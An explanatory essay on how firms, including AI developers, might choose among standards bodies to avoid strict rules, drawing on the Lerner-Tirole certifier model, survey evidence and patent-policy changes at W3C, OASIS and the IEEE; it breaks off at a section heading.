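# Forum shopping by AI developers among standards bodies

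## What standards bodies do and how a firm can shop among them

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, guidelines or features for a product, service, process or system. Standards cover things like the width of railway tracks, the shape of electrical plugs and the radio signals of Wi-Fi. An organisation that writes and publishes them is a standards body. Contreras (2017), in *Technical Standards, Standards-Setting Organizations and Intellectual Property*, cites one count of 548 active bodies worldwide and another, which includes small industry groups, of nearly 1,000. Their subjects overlap and no authority divides the work among them, so a firm with a technology to standardise can often choose where to take it. Forum shopping means choosing a venue (the standards body or similar forum that hosts the work) because its rules or members favour the result the chooser wants.

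Forum shopping matters for AI because several bodies are now writing AI standards, and some of that work covers how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. If developers can take this work to whichever body demands the least, strict rules at any one body will have little effect. AI standards are still new, whereas telecom, web and cybersecurity standards have several decades of history.

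*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) sorts standards into three categories. Measurement standards define how to measure a quantity such as length or temperature, performance standards set a minimum that a product or person must reach, and compatibility standards make different firms' products work together. Governments have traditionally written measurement standards and many performance standards, while private groups write most compatibility standards.

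A standard's category affects how freely a firm can move its work between venues. Nobody gains from being the only user of a compatibility standard, so a firm that takes one to a new venue has to bring rivals and customers along. But a firm can apply a test or a minimum level to its own product whatever others do. Most of the well-documented moves concern compatibility standards, whereas tests of AI systems are closer to measurement and performance standards. AI developers may therefore find it easier to change venue than makers of phones or browsers did.

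### From proposal to publication

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country. According to ISO's description of its procedure, work begins with a proposal, and the national bodies in the relevant technical committee have three months to vote on it. The proposal needs a simple majority and at least five members that will actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who act as individuals rather than national delegates, then writes drafts until its members agree on the best technical solution. The parent committee comments and votes on the draft, several times if necessary, until it reaches consensus.

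All ISO members then have three months to vote and comment. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so a minority only slightly larger than a quarter can block it. A two-month final ballot has the same thresholds, and ISO's central office publishes the result. The proposal, enquiry and final ballots alone take eight months, and IMSM, a consultancy that helps firms apply ISO standards, estimates that the whole process takes about three years.

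Other bodies follow a similar path, but their thresholds and openness vary. ISO and the British national body, BSI, let the public comment on drafts, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British project that follows AI standards, while some bodies show drafts only to members or selected groups. Many formal bodies also accept a finished text from outside and put it straight to a late ballot. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Delimatsis, Kanevskaia and Verghese, 2019) gives the example of the OpenDocument file format, which the software consortium OASIS wrote and ISO adopted in 2006. This short cut makes forum shopping more attractive, because a firm can settle a text among allies and still get a formal body's name on it.

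### Three kinds of venue

Formal bodies, which governments officially recognise, include ISO, the IEC (its sister organisation for electrical technology), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the three European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A company cannot join ISO, but it can take part through its national body, which nominates experts and casts the country's vote. In most Western countries the national body grew out of private initiative, but in China, South Korea, Japan and Canada it is a government agency. Formal bodies are slow largely because they have to hear many conflicting interests.

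A consortium is a standards body that companies found and run under membership and voting rules they choose. *The Technical Standardization Ecosystem and Institutional Decision Making* (Baron, Contreras and colleagues, 2020) describes a large number of consortia that appear and dissolve every year. Some consist of a few firms working on a single product, such as the DVD. Small groups of like-minded firms can work fast, but the interests of the strongest members heavily influence the rules.

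The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization brings together makers of antivirus software and the laboratories that test their products. Its decisions pass with the votes of half the makers and half the laboratories, and makers outnumber laboratories. In 2018 it adopted a standard for antivirus tests. NSS Labs, a member laboratory, then sued the organisation and three makers, alleging that makers could now refuse tests by any laboratory that did not follow the standard.

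Government agencies also write standards, especially on health, safety and the environment. Officials at an agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invite comments and then decide the text themselves, without a vote by members. The pace depends partly on politics. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025), NIST's AI documents can arise from presidential orders or legislation.

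Several of the most important bodies fit none of these descriptions well. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society that writes the Wi-Fi standards, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains internet protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes web standards. Their authority comes from their technical standing and their existing standards. They can be slow. In the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, engineers vote as individuals and a proposal needs 75% support. The 802.11n version of Wi-Fi took six years, from September 2003 to September 2009.

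### Why a firm wants an endorsement

A firm can sell its technology without a standards body's endorsement, and some technologies have become standards through sales alone. But endorsement improves the odds, because customers and rivals are more willing to invest in a technology when several firms have agreed on it and a respected body has approved it.

It also has legal value, which Baron and colleagues describe under three systems of rules. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules direct member states to use international standards, where possible, when they regulate traded goods. US policy favors standards from private bodies with open and balanced procedures, both in regulation and in government purchasing. EU law leaves the technical detail of much product legislation to the European bodies. A closed group may not qualify for such treatment. The WTO's Appellate Body found that an invitation-only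 body could not produce international standards within the meaning of the WTO agreement.

In some markets, firms can sell only products that meet a particular standard. A private German body for gas and water began to require that the seals in copper pipe fittings survive 3,000 hours in boiling water. The Italian manufacturer Fra.bo, which had met the earlier standard and had no part in writing the new one, failed the test and could not get the certificate it needed to sell in Germany. Where the law relies on one body's standard, a firm gains nothing by turning to another body.

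### Patents and licensing

Patents cause more disputes over the rules of standards bodies than any other subject. A standard often includes patented inventions, so nobody can follow it without a licence. Baron and colleagues cite a count of 45,279 patents on the 4G mobile standard alone. To keep patent owners from blocking users or naming any price, most bodies ask participants to disclose such patents, to promise FRAND licensing, or both. FRAND licensing means licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may include a fee, and few bodies specify what fee is reasonable. Some bodies, including the W3C, ask participants to promise licences without a fee, known as royalty-free licensing. A body that replaces FRAND with royalty-free licensing asks patent owners to give up income. Researchers can measure such changes using the date of the new rule, firms' written declarations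 about their patents, and membership lists that show who left. Patent rules, including the IEEE's much-disputed revision of 2015, are therefore the best-measured case of a body asking more of its members.

### What a firm can do when a venue tightens

When a standards body asks more of participants or refuses what some of them want, a firm that objects can argue inside the body, threaten to leave, move the work to another body, found a new one, or decline to take part. Delimatsis and colleagues analyse these choices using the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 theory of how customers and members react when an organisation gets worse. In this theory, exit means leaving the organisation, and voice is "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. Loyalty is an attachment, partly calculated, that delays exit and makes members more inclined to complain before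 leaving.

A firm can exit a standards body by giving up its membership. Motorola left VITA, a small body for computer hardware standards, after opposing its new patent rules. A firm can also use the possibility of leaving to bargain, as some members of ETSI did over patent rules in 1993.

Members have more ways to exercise voice. They can develop the standard in another forum and bring it back, refuse to follow the new rules, delay the work, appeal within the body, or turn to a higher authority or the courts. Bodies rarely expel members for refusing, so a patent owner that will not promise a licence mainly risks having its technology left out of the standard. Delimatsis and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had deliberately delayed work over licensing rules.

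Baron and colleagues class moving the work elsewhere as voice, although it looks like exit, because the firms usually keep their membership, the new group serves one project and does not set out to replace the old body, and the finished text often returns to the old body for approval. They call this "stepping out of the room" and distinguish it from "voting with their feet", which is moving a project for good. The voice label suits work that comes back, but if the work stays away, the original body has lost the project even if every firm goes on paying its dues. Forum shopping concerns the piece of work, so a firm can engage in it without resigning from any standards body.

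Delimatsis and colleagues based their account partly on ten interviews, most of them with current or former staff of technology-owning companies. Their research centre had also received money from Qualcomm, which opposed the IEEE's 2015 policy. The typology does not depend on the interviews or the funding, but their judgements about motives deserve some caution.

Moving to another standards body is often difficult. A firm has to persuade other participants to move with it, and it leaves behind a reputation and working relationships that took years to build. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that leaving is a realistic option mainly at the start of a project, before patents and earlier decisions tie the work to its venue. But large firms already have seats in many bodies. Contreras reports that several big computing and electronics companies were active in fifty or more in 2013.

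The difficulty of leaving a body also influences which bodies are willing to tighten their rules. Baron and colleagues find contentious patent rules chiefly at bodies such as the IEEE and the W3C, which members cannot easily leave. If bodies tighten their rules mostly when they expect members to stay, the historical record will show fewer moves to other bodies than the same rules would have caused at bodies that are easier to leave. Many AI standards bodies are young and have few established standards, so they would have less hold on their members.

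### Telling forum shopping from an ordinary move

Firms also move work between standards bodies for reasons other than avoiding a rule. The most common reason, according to Delimatsis and colleagues, is impatience with a slow process or a deadlocked committee. When no proposal for 802.11n could win enough votes, Intel, Broadcom and other firms worked out a compromise in a consortium of their own and brought it back to the IEEE. Firms may also move a project because another body has the specialists it needs, or because the subject falls outside the first body's scope. Duplication can arise even when no firm moves its work, because, as ICC observes, standards bodies often start new projects to follow a trend when a small change to an existing standard would do.

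Four conditions, taken together, separate forum shopping from moves of this kind:

1. A venue tightened.
2. The same work appeared elsewhere.
3. The new venue asked less on that point.
4. Evidence ties the move to the tightening.

Without a tightening of standards, the firm had nothing to escape, and its choice of body may reflect only habit or convenience. But requiring a tightening excludes firms that choose a lenient body from the outset. Economists also count that as forum shopping, and Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled it formally in 2006. A count based on the four conditions will therefore be too low.

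A firm that resigns from a standards body, or stays and refuses to sign, is protesting. To count as forum shopping, the work also has to reappear at another body. But reappearance alone proves little, because the same text normally appears at more than one body. In a large sample that Baron and colleagues cite, the average standard had 1.14 equivalents at other bodies.

A move counts as forum shopping only if the new venue requires less on the disputed point, because some firms leave in search of stricter rules. The Wireless Gigabit Alliance, a consortium for fast short-range wireless links, arose in reaction to an IEEE patent policy that did not allow royalty-free work. Its founders wanted patent owners to give up more than the IEEE required.

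Evidence of motive can come from public statements, minutes, votes or interviews. Dates alone can mislead. About twenty members of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group ran a private group called DensiFi alongside the official one. DensiFi broke up in 2016, the year after the IEEE changed its patent policy, but Delimatsis and colleagues report that the group's purpose was apparently to speed up the work and had no direct connection with the policy. Firms seldom announce that they moved to avoid a rule, so requiring evidence of motive will exclude some real cases. *Making the rules* (Baron, Contreras and colleagues, 2019), a European Commission study with 17 case studies and a survey of participants, is the broadest attempt to ask firms about their motives. It found some evidence that firms had moved work because they disagreed with a body's patent policy. Delimatsis and colleagues considered it unproven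 that the existence of rival venues restrains what bodies ask of their members.

Whether a firm moved a standard to gain an advantage and whether anyone adopted it are separate questions. Most industrial standards are voluntary, as the historians Yates and Murphy point out, so a firm can get exactly the text it wanted and still find that few others adopt it. A standard that moved for innocent reasons can become widely used. People in the industry estimated, in six interviews with Delimatsis and colleagues, that only about a quarter of the standards a body produces gain wide acceptance. As a rough baseline, this suggests that most standards that never move also fail to gain wide acceptance.

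## A model of how a sponsor chooses its certifier

A firm that can choose its standards body will not always pick the most lenient one. An endorsement helps only if customers believe it, and they have little reason to believe a body that approves almost everything. A tougher body is less likely to endorse a technology, but its endorsement persuades more people. Lerner and Tirole (2006) express this trade-off mathematically in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. They call the firm that proposes a technology and wants it endorsed the sponsor, and any organisation that decides whether to endorse it a certifier.

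### The sponsor, the body and the users

The sponsor first picks a standards body and offers users a concession, which is something it gives up to make the proposal more attractive, such as patent royalties. The body then studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it.

The benefit to users is U = a + b + c. Here a is the proposal's known appeal, which everyone can judge in advance and which is lower when good rival technologies exist. The variable b is its hidden quality, which neither the users nor the sponsor know but the body finds out, and c is the size of the concession. Users get zero without the standard, so they adopt it only if they expect U to be at least zero.

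The sponsor earns a profit π(c) if users adopt. Profit falls as the concession grows, and each further concession costs the sponsor at least as much as the one before.

Bodies differ in their sympathy for the sponsor, measured by α. A body endorses a proposal if U + απ(c) is at least zero. A body with an α of 0 considers only users, while one with an α of 1 gives the sponsor's profit the same weight as users' benefit and will endorse some proposals that leave users slightly worse off. In the basic model, there are bodies with every value of α because anyone can found a new one.

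### Why weak proposals need stricter bodies

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the steps of the derivation. A body with sympathy α endorses every proposal whose hidden quality reaches a cut-off k, where

k = −[a + c + απ(c)].

A more sympathetic body has a lower cut-off. Users never see b, but they know which body endorsed the proposal and can work out its cut-off. They therefore expect the proposal's quality to be m(k), the average for all proposals above the cut-off, and they adopt if a + c + m(k) is at least zero.

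The sponsor wants the best chance of endorsement, so for any given concession it chooses the lowest cut-off that users will still accept, where a + c + m(k) = 0. If the proposal's known appeal is lower, the sponsor must make a larger concession, choose a certifier with a higher cut-off, or both.

The sponsor divides the burden by weighing a higher chance of endorsement against lower profit. A small extra concession makes users easier to satisfy, so the sponsor can use a body with a lower cut-off. Per unit conceded, the chance of endorsement rises by a proportion 1/(m(k) − k) and profit falls by a proportion −π′(c)/π(c), where π′(c) is the rate at which profit changes with the concession. The sponsor keeps conceding until the two proportions are equal, or concedes nothing if the proportional loss of profit is larger from the start.

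Lerner and Tirole assume that the gap between m(k) and k shrinks as the cut-off rises, which is true of most familiar probability distributions. Weak proposals need high cut-offs, where the gap is small and an extra concession gains a lot, so their sponsors concede more.

The same equations determine α, the chosen body's sympathy for the sponsor. Subtracting the body's condition at the cut-off from the users' condition gives m(k) − k = απ(c). If the sponsor concedes nothing, π(c) is fixed, so a smaller gap between m(k) and k means a smaller α. If it does concede, the equations reduce to 1 + απ′(c) = 0, so α = −1/π′(c), which is the amount users gain for each unit of profit the sponsor gives up. As concessions grow and become more costly to the sponsor, α falls or stays the same. Sponsors of weak proposals therefore choose stricter bodies and make larger concessions, while the sponsor of an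 attractive technology can choose a friendly body and concede little.

Royalties are a special case, because every dollar the sponsor forgoes is a dollar users keep. Then π′(c) is −1 and α is 1, so a sponsor that charges a royalty picks a body that weighs both sides equally. If a sponsor has cut its royalty to zero and users are still unconvinced, it has to go to a stricter body.

### A worked example

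Suppose that b is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 and that π(c) = 1 − 2c, so each unit conceded costs the sponsor two. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lerner and Tirole. The average quality above a cut-off k is (1 + k)/2, and the chance of endorsement is (1 − k)/2. The users' condition then gives k = −1 − 2a − 2c, which makes the chance of endorsement 1 + a + c. The sponsor's expected profit is

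(1 + a + c)(1 − 2c),

which is highest at c = −(1 + 2a)/4. If that formula gives a negative number, the sponsor concedes nothing.

| Known appeal (a) | Sympathy of chosen body (α) | Concession (c) | Lowest quality endorsed (k) | Chance of endorsement | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.245 |

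The middle row shows why the sponsor chooses neither a friendlier body nor a stricter one. At a = −0.5, a body with α = 0.9 would endorse any proposal with quality above −0.4. Endorsed proposals would have an average quality of 0.3, so users would expect a benefit of −0.2 and would not adopt. A body with α = 0.2 would convince users, but it would endorse only 35% of proposals.

Between the second and third rows, the sponsor starts to make concessions, and α stops falling and stays at 0.5 because in this example the sponsor always loses twice what users gain from a concession. The cut-off still rises from 0 to 0.3, because the weaker proposal must be higher quality to pass the same test. If a is zero or more, users adopt without any endorsement.

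The example also shows when a change of rules would make a sponsor leave. Suppose the body in the middle row starts requiring a concession of 0.1. The chance of endorsement stays at 0.5, but expected profit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The sponsor will do better at any body that requires no concession and has an α between 0.3 and 0.5. If every other body is stricter than that, or too friendly to sponsors for users to believe, the sponsor will stay and concede. The same rule would not affect the sponsor in the bottom row, which already concedes 0.15. The model therefore predicts that tighter rules first drive away the sponsors of attractive technologies, whose departure does a standards body the most harm.

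These results depend on users knowing how lenient each body is. If users in the middle row mistook a body with α = 0.9 for one with α = 0.5, the sponsor would pass 70% of the time and users would lose 0.2 on average. The model also assumes that a body reports what it finds, which researchers have tested in experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit.

Lerner and Tirole also assume that the sponsor does not know its own quality. In Gill and Sgroi's model, in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, the sponsor knows its quality and chooses either the toughest or the softest test available. A firm that has tested its own product thoroughly before approaching a reviewer may therefore choose a very tough or very soft one.

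The sponsor in the 2006 model also applies only once. In *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), applicants can try again, and many start with a demanding certifier and move down after a rejection, as authors do with scientific journals. Most certifiers keep rejections secret, so buyers suspect that anything with a second-tier certificate failed elsewhere. That suspicion gives other applicants a further reason to try a demanding certifier first, which in turn justifies the suspicion. This later model fits better than the 2006 one when a sponsor takes a refused proposal to a less demanding body.

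### Testing the model on about sixty bodies

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) tested the model in a revised version of *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. They collected the rules of 59 standards bodies, almost all of them in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They started with a legal scholar's list of bodies that had the computer maker Sun Microsystems as a member or observer, and added more from other lists. They used bylaws, websites, a survey and interviews to determine the rules in force in October 2002.

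Nobody can observe α directly, so they built a score from zero to four. A body got one point for each of these features:

- It was a special interest group, a narrow type of consortium that often admits only patent owners.
- All its members were companies.
- It approved standards by simple majority, which makes endorsement easier than a supermajority or consensus does.
- It was founded after 1995, since people in the field thought that newer bodies had adopted more sponsor-friendly rules.

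A body earned one point on the concession score if it required at least FRAND licensing, another if it required royalty-free licensing, and another if it required members to submit disputes to a binding procedure. Chiao and colleagues counted a duty to hand patents over to the body, or to license them on its orders, as royalty-free licensing.

The friendlier bodies asked for less, as the model predicts. Bodies that required royalty-free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, against 1.6 for the rest, and those with binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4, against 1.6. The correlation between the friendliness and concession scores was −0.53. In an ordered logit regression, a method for outcomes that can be ranked but not measured exactly, the coefficient on friendliness was −1.13, so each extra point of friendliness cut the odds of a higher concession score by about two-thirds.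 With controls for the type of technology, the coefficient was −1.36. The paper labels the figures beside these coefficients, 0.30 and 0.35, as t-statistics, but they appear to be standard errors. If so, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either result.

Being a special interest group and having only corporate members accounted for most of the relationship. The other two features, the voting rule and the founding date, had weaker effects. None of the all-corporate bodies required royalty-free licences, compared with 24% of the others.

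#### Where bodies are few

With only a few bodies, the theory no longer predicts a clear link between friendliness and concessions. A friendly body may have to demand large concessions for users to trust its endorsement, while a strict body may have to ask for little to attract sponsors of strong technologies. Chiao and colleagues therefore counted how many other bodies worked in the same technical sub-field, about 14 on average, and split the sample at the median.

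The reported link is tighter in the crowded sub-fields, but the evidence for a difference is thin. The coefficient on friendliness was −1.55 in the crowded half and −1.32 in the less crowded half, with standard errors above 0.5 and fewer than 30 bodies in each. The contrast looks sharper when the regression includes the four features separately, with three statistically significant in the crowded half and none in the other. But the estimate for special interest groups in the less crowded half is −35.79 with a standard error of 229, which suggests that the sample was too small for the method.

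#### Maturity and disclosure

The model also predicts that sponsors of attractive technologies choose friendlier bodies. Attractiveness is hard to measure, so Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of the standards in a body's sub-field, reasoning that technical doubts are resolved over time. Bodies in mature sub-fields had an average friendliness score of 1.7, compared with 1.1 elsewhere, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Their regression is harder to interpret because they describe a positive relationship, but the published coefficient is negative. Maturity is also only a rough measure of how attractive any single proposal is, so this part of the test adds little support for the model.

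They found a clearer pattern in rules on disclosing patents. Disclosure protects users from surprise demands for payment, but sponsors dislike it because it shows rivals which patents matter and what the firm plans to do. Only 5% of the bodies with a rule requiring members to disclose granted patents also required royalty-free licences, compared with 38% of the bodies without a disclosure rule. One likely reason is that a royalty-free promise also covers undisclosed patents, so users have less need to know about them.

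#### What the data cannot settle

The data describe the rules of standards bodies but do not record which body each sponsor chose. The same pattern could have arisen without any forum shopping, since companies that write the rules for a company-only body will probably make them lenient. The data also cover a single date, so they cannot show whether sponsors left when a body tightened its rules.

Bodies that had closed before the survey are missing too, because they left no website or contact person. If bodies with an unpopular mix of rules tended to fail, the survivors would fit the model better than the full population did. The sample was also not random, and it covers written rules, which courts do not always enforce. The survey is good evidence that friendliness and low demands go together, but testing whether firms move when a body tightens its rules requires evidence from before and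 after particular changes.

### Harm to people outside the market

Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice when a standard is mildly attractive. The worked example helps explain why. In all three rows users expect to gain nothing, so the sponsor's profit equals the total gain to the sponsor and users, and maximising that profit also maximises the total. A stricter body would leave users with a small gain, but it would refuse some proposals that would benefit the sponsor more than they would harm users.

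This reasoning covers only the sponsor and the users. Lerner and Tirole extend the model to several categories of users and to users who benefit from one another's adoption, but not to people outside the market. Those people matter a great deal in AI safety. For example, if criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, the attack can harm patients who neither built the system nor chose to use it.

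The following extension is original here and is not part of Lerner and Tirole's paper. Suppose that each adoption causes harm of 0.3 to outsiders, and take the sponsor with a = −0.5. One body with α = 0.5 ignores the harm and endorses any b of at least 0, as before. A second body, also with α = 0.5, subtracts the harm and endorses only if

−0.5 + b + 0.5 − 0.3 ≥ 0,

so b has to be at least 0.3. The chance of endorsement drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and so does the sponsor's expected profit. Users would prefer the second body, since adopting what it endorses brings them an average benefit of 0.15 instead of zero. But the sponsor makes the choice, and users will accept the first body's endorsement, so the sponsor goes there.

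The harm does not affect either decision. At 0.3, it is small compared with the sponsor's profit of 1, and the total gain after subtracting harm is higher at the body that ignores it (0.35) than at the body that counts it (roughly 0.30). Avoiding the stricter body is therefore not always bad for society. But if the harm were 1.2, the body that counts it would refuse every proposal, while the sponsor would still win endorsement from the other body half the time. Each adoption would cause an average net loss of 0.2.

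Requiring every body to take outside harm into account would not by itself prevent this. With harm of 0.3, the sponsor could go to a body with α = 0.8, whose extra sympathy exactly cancels the deduction and brings the cut-off back to zero. A regulator would also have to fix the level that products must reach.

If liability rules made users pay for the harm of 0.3, the product's known appeal would fall from −0.5 to −0.8, putting the sponsor in the bottom row of the table. The sponsor would then accept a cut-off of 0.3 and offer a concession of 0.15, even with no restriction on its choice of body. A law that recognised only one body's standard would also remove the problem, if that body took the harm into account.

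Users may also care about outsiders when no law requires them to, and environmental labels indicate how much. In 1993 a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund set up the Forest Stewardship Council to certify well-managed forests. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave its members more flexibility. Fischer and Lyon report in *Competing Environmental Labels* that the Council's label later covered 143 million hectares worldwide, while the industry scheme and others under the same umbrella programme covered 232 million.

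Fischer and Lyon modelled this kind of competition. Buyers in their model pay more for greener products, and firms differ in how much it costs them to improve. A campaign group sets one label to maximise total improvement, and an industry association sets another to maximise profits. In one numerical example, 15.6% of firms adopt the campaign group's label when it is the only one, and it requires an improvement of 9 units. When the industry adds a label that requires about 1.5 units, the stricter label's share drops to 8.4% and 42% of firms take the weaker one. Multiplying each requirement by its share gives an average improvement of about 1.4 units per firm in both cases. Under other assumptions about costs, they found that the environment can end up worse off with two labels than with the campaign group's alone, even when buyers understand both labels perfectly. If buyers would not pay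 extra for greener products, no firm in the model would adopt either label.

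## What happened when standards bodies tightened their patent rules

Standards bodies change their patent rules about once a year, according to Delimatsis and colleagues, and most of the changes are minor. The five exceptions are one that ETSI proposed in 1993 and four that W3C, OASIS, VITA and the IEEE introduced between 2003 and 2015. Under each, patent owners were expected to give up money or bargaining power.

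Changes to patent rules can serve as natural experiments because they take effect on a known date for some firms and not for others. If the affected firms cut back while similar unaffected firms carry on, the gap between them is an estimate of the rule's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the new rule.

### A threat at ETSI and a resignation at VITA

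In 1993 ETSI, the European telecommunications body, proposed requiring members to automatically license any essential patent they had not disclosed. An essential patent covers something that every product following the standard has to use. A large firm owns thousands of patents and cannot easily check them all against every draft standard, so under this rule it could have lost control of a valuable one through an oversight. Information technology firms objected, some members threatened to leave, and ETSI abandoned the proposal. In 1994 it adopted FRAND licensing under pressure from the European Commission.

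Because the rule never took effect, nobody can measure how many firms would have left. ETSI backed down before any work moved to another venue, so a count of such moves will miss cases like this one.

From 2007 VITA, the small body for computer hardware standards, required patent owners to declare, before a standard was final, the highest royalty they would charge, so that members could compare prices while they could still choose another technology. Motorola resigned over the new rules, but a resignation alone is not forum shopping. *Preserving the Royalty-free Standards Ecosystem* (Contreras, Bekkers and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Contreras found no evidence that rules of this kind caused measurable harm on a number of variables.

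VITA and W3C are among the few standards bodies that require participants to make a patent licensing promise. A firm that objects to the terms has to accept them or leave. Most other bodies, including the IEEE, let a firm refuse to make the promise and still take part, so objections there are less likely to end in resignations.

### Royalty-free licensing at W3C and OASIS

In 2003 W3C replaced FRAND licensing with royalty-free licensing. Participants keep their patents. An owner can require anyone who takes its free licence to license their own essential patents, also for free, to every user of the standard. Contreras and colleagues call this condition universal reciprocity. It prevents a firm from using everyone else's patents for free while charging for its own.

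Timothy Simcoe of Boston University and Qing Zhang of Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, studied both this change and the IEEE's 2015 policy in a 2021 paper. They found little or no measurable decline in participation or innovation in the patent-intensive parts of either body, according to Unified Patents' *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect*. Unified Patents, a company that challenges patents on behalf of its members, supported their work.

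The W3C result is plausible even without the study. Most firms that write web standards earn their money from products and services, so they lose little in royalties and gain free use of their rivals' patents. W3C's counsel, Wendy Seltzer, said in Managing IP's *Standards bodies reveal IPR policy considerations* that even IBM, traditionally a strong supporter of patents, favoured royalty-free licensing. Royalty-free terms have not stopped web standards from spreading. Contreras and colleagues, who included Simcoe and were writing in defence of royalty-free rules, cite a 2014 count in which 18 of the 44 standards in a smartphone were royalty-free.

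An average across a whole body can still hide the loss of particular projects. In 2003, for example, a group of firms submitted BPEL, a language for describing business processes, to OASIS, which had not yet introduced its royalty-free option.

OASIS, the software consortium, began to allow royalty-free working groups in April 2005. In *Are You Still in?*, Stoll (2014) studied who joined and how long they stayed, using survival analysis, a statistical method for the time until an event such as a resignation. Significantly fewer new members joined after the change. Non-profit research organisations and systems integrators (companies that assemble computer systems for clients) made up a larger share of the newcomers. Makers of physical goods stayed longer than before.

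The shift in membership fits the theory better than the fall in numbers does. Firms that sell hardware or services benefit when the technology in their products is free, while a firm that earns its money from software patents has less reason to join. But Stoll's result is a correlation, and recruitment at a consortium also depends on how fashionable its subject is. Membership records also don't show whether a firm that never joined OASIS took its work to another body, kept its technology to itself or never had a project in mind.

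### The IEEE's 2015 policy

The IEEE asks owners of essential patents for a letter of assurance. An owner can promise not to enforce its patents, promise licences that are free or on FRAND terms, state that it knows of no essential patents, or decline to promise anything. A letter that declines is known as a negative letter. Until 2015 the rules left "reasonable" largely undefined. In February of that year the IEEE adopted a policy that defined it and limited what owners could do to enforce their patents. The main changes were these:

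- **Value.** A reasonable rate excludes any value that a patent gains from being in the standard. Once Wi-Fi uses a particular method, every maker needs it, even if another method would have worked almost as well. The owner may charge for the method's own merit but not for that dependence.
- **Royalty base.** The rate should reflect what the invention adds to the smallest saleable product that uses it, which is often a chip and not the finished phone or laptop. Existing licences count as a guide only if the owner did not obtain them by threatening an injunction, a court order that stops sales.
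- **Injunctions.** An owner that has promised licences may not seek an injunction unless the other firm refuses to take part in court proceedings over the terms or to obey the result, including the result of a first appeal.
- **Who gets a licence.** The promise covers makers of components as well as makers of finished products.

The royalty base affects how much a patent owner can collect. A hypothetical 1% royalty brings in $4 on a $400 phone but only 4 cents on a $4 chip. The parties could agree on a higher percentage of the chip's price, but the owner would find it hard to defend asking for the 100% needed to collect the same $4. The limit on injunctions further weakens the owner's position, because a firm that uses the patent without paying risks little more than having to pay a reasonable fee later.

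*Standard-Setting and the Incentives to Innovate* (Bonani, 2023) lists Qualcomm, Ericsson, Alcatel-Lucent, InterDigital and General Electric among the companies that refused to give letters under the new terms. Apple, Broadcom, Dell, Hewlett Packard, Intel and Samsung welcomed the policy. The split largely follows business interests, since several objectors depended on licensing income and the supporters mostly sold products that use the standards.

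The objectors also attacked the procedure. Qualcomm said that more than 15 major technology companies had opposed the changes and had no voice in drafting them (*Qualcomm responds to updated IEEE standards-related patent policy*, Electronic Design, 2015). Legal scholars whom Bonani cites agree that large users of the standards dominated the drafting and that technology developers joined only in its final stages. *Study Finds IEEE's 2015 Patent Policy Sowing Uncertainty and Slowing Innovation* (Madigan and Mossoff, 2018) reports the economist Gregory Sidak's finding that the IEEE rejected comments against the changes at nearly twice the rate of comments in favour. That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because opponents of a draft usually ask for larger changes than its supporters do.

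The objectors had other venues available. In April 2015, Scott Morton and Shapiro, who approved of the reform, feared in *Patent Assertions* that no other major standards body was about to follow the IEEE. But an objector did not have to move to avoid the new terms. A negative letter does not automatically exclude a patent owner or its technology from a standard, and the IEEE went on approving standards for which letters were negative or missing. A patent owner could stay in the Wi-Fi group, keep voting and see its technology adopted without promising anything. Moving the work would have meant giving up the Wi-Fi name and persuading chip makers to follow.

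### The partial retreat of 2023

The US Department of Justice supported the policy in a February 2015 letter. In September 2020 it replaced that letter, saying that people had wrongly cited it as an endorsement and describing the policy's terms as friendly to patent users. In April 2021 the department classed the 2020 letter as "advocacy" and seemingly reinstated the original, according to Haas and Singh (2023).

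The IEEE's governing board then approved changes to the policy itself in September 2022, and they took effect on 1 January 2023, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Announces Decision on Its Standards-related Patent Policy* (2022). The current text, in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, keeps the definition of a reasonable rate and still covers makers of components. But the factors for setting the rate are now "optional considerations", and the parties may value an invention by its contribution to the smallest saleable product or at "another appropriate value level". A patent owner that has promised licences may not seek an injunction against a firm that is willing to negotiate in good faith, and going to court over the price does not by itself make a firm unwilling.

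Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Comparative Patent Remedies' *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022) calls it a retreat "to some degree". Luken and Tierney (2023), who favour the 2015 rules, consider the new ones "substantively modest" but vague enough to invite abuse. The biggest practical change is that a patent owner no longer has to wait for a first appeal before seeking an injunction if the other firm will not negotiate.

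The IEEE said it wanted clearer processes and more options for those involved. It did not mention lost projects or departing members. It retreated after years of refused letters and a public reversal by the Department of Justice, so the objectors may have won part of what they wanted by complaining and refusing, without any work leaving the IEEE.

### Counting letters, delays and documents

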